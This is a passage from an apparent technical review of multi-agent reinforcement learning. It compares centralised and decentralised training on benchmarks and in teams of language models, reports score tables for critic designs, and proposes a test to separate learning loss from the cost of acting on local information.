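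The Climb Game has nothing to observe, so these losses come entirely from learning. DCMAC's result suggests that choosing actions separately is enough to cause them. A single controller can learn that action a is good when both agents choose it. DCMAC adjusts each agent's probabilities separately, and while the agents are still choosing at random, the average reward for a is negative because the −30 outweighs the 11.

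No single type of cost explained the maintenance policies' losses across algorithms. When the researchers broke down the extra cost of each policy, they found that some repaired too much, some inspected or repaired at the wrong times, and others accepted too much risk.

### Central and local training on other benchmarks

MAPPO and IPPO agents have the same information when they act, so the best decentralised policy is the same for both. Any difference between their scores is therefore a difference in learning loss, even if nobody knows the optimum.

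The learning loss can be very large. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that MAPPO scored 1.92 and IPPO −23.19 after 5,000 training episodes. A third method, in which each agent learned to adjust its own reward signal, scored −24.20, no better than IPPO. The IPPO agents' learning loss was at least 25 points, and larger if MAPPO also fell short of the optimum.

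The ranking of methods is less consistent on other benchmarks. In *TABX*, IPPO sometimes beats MAPPO, but QMIX does better than independent Q-learning in several scenarios, so central training seems to help value-based methods there more reliably than it helps PPO.

The labels also vary between papers. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines centralised training as all agents sharing one network that learns from everyone's experience. By that definition, the "decentralised" IPPO agents in the maintenance study trained centrally. A shared network uses data more efficiently, while separate networks let agents specialise but usually take longer to train.

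### Teams of language models

Some researchers now treat teams of language models as Dec-POMDPs. Each model's observation is its prompt, its action is a complete response, and the team receives one reward for the combined result. Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, 2026) trained pairs of small models to work in parallel and compared a central critic with local ones. They also tested a method without a critic and a single larger model that answered in one turn.

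In the writing tasks, each model wrote part of a text. In the coding task, one model wrote a helper function for the other's program. In the building tasks, the models placed blocks in the game Minecraft, and in one of these they also had to fight off spiders. The scores are percentages, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Turns | Central critic | Local critics | No critic | Larger single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
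| Summarising posts | 1 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| Writing introductions | 1 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.1 | 95.3 |
| Coding | 2 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 74.3 | 62.5 |
| Building letters | 4 | 68.5 | 44.6 | 50.6 | 49.8 |
| Building a house | 4 | 52.7 | 46.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 |

The kind of critic made almost no difference in the writing tasks, which take one turn and give detailed rewards. The models with local critics scored 16 points lower in coding and 24 points lower in building letters. Critics are used only during training, so these gaps are again differences in learning loss.

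In theory, accurate local and central critics lead to the same average policy updates, but Liu and colleagues explain that the local critics did not become accurate because the partner's policy kept changing. Sparse rewards made this worse, since one wrong token can make a whole program fail. The local critics had these problems even though they received information they would normally lack about how much of the task was complete.

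The method without a critic, a team version of GRPO, nearly matched the central critic in coding but needed about 5,000 training steps to stabilise instead of 2,000. GRPO scores each response against the average for a group of responses. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), it becomes unstable in teams unless the scores are normalised separately for each agent.

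The larger single model's score is not a substitute for the pooled-information bound. No decentralised team can beat that bound, but the pair with a central critic beat the single model by 19 points at building letters. The single model also differs from the pair in size, training and number of turns, so comparing them doesn't measure the reward lost by using only local information.

In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) found that dividing the work seemed to lower the success rate on one task. One model could read a file system and the other could change it, so the first had to send each file's location a turn before the second could use it. A single model that did both succeeded 66.9% of the time, compared with 58.9% for a pair trained with a central critic.

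They then added a small network that summarises what each model knows. During training, this network learns to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's next action, using the true answers as labels. When the models act, it uses only information that its own model already has. The results for all six tasks, in per cent, were:

| Task | Single model | Pair with central critic | Pair with added network |
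|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Searching across languages | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
| Combining several sources | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Operating a phone | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Managing files | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

The pair's success rate at managing files rose by 14 points even though the pair received no extra information while acting, so at least that much of its earlier shortfall was learning loss. The need to hand over information therefore did not cause its original 8-point deficit against the single model. These numbers are rough because the file task had only 13 test problems, so the 8-point deficit amounts to about one problem.

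### A test that would separate the two losses

To separate the two losses, researchers need the value of the best decentralised policy, or at least tight bounds on it. For the maintenance system that needs one component, three of the four relevant costs are known at least approximately:

| Agents act on | Best possible cost | Best learned costs |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | about 50.4, possibly lower | 50.8 to 53.8 |
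| Own belief only | unknown, at most 53.6 | 53.6 to 58.2 |

The two-component version would be a good problem on which to compute the missing number. It has nine states and nine joint actions instead of 81 of each, and costs after step 20 carry about 1% of the total weight, so a planner could stop at that step. The components deteriorate independently, so clustering could merge any histories that leave an agent with the same belief at the same step. Even if an exact solution took too long to compute, the policy search and bounds of Koops and colleagues could give a range for the optimum.

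The planner should let each agent's policy depend on the time as well as on its belief. A central controller doesn't need the time in an infinite-horizon problem, but a separate agent can use it to predict when its partner will make a repair. The learned policies in the maintenance study did not take the time as an input, and any loss from this would count as learning loss.

If the best decentralised policy performed about as well as the centralised one, nearly all the loss would come from learning, and better algorithms might remove it. If it performed only about as well as the best learned policy, much further improvement would require letting the agents communicate.

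Nobody can compute these optima for language-model teams. Researchers could train the same pair of models twice with the same algorithm, once with separate histories and once with each model seeing the other's history while it acts. The difference in reward would be only a rough estimate of the loss from acting on local information, because extra information can also make learning harder. DCMAC's best policy cost slightly more than IACC's, even though DCMAC's agents saw every belief and IACC's agents saw only their own.
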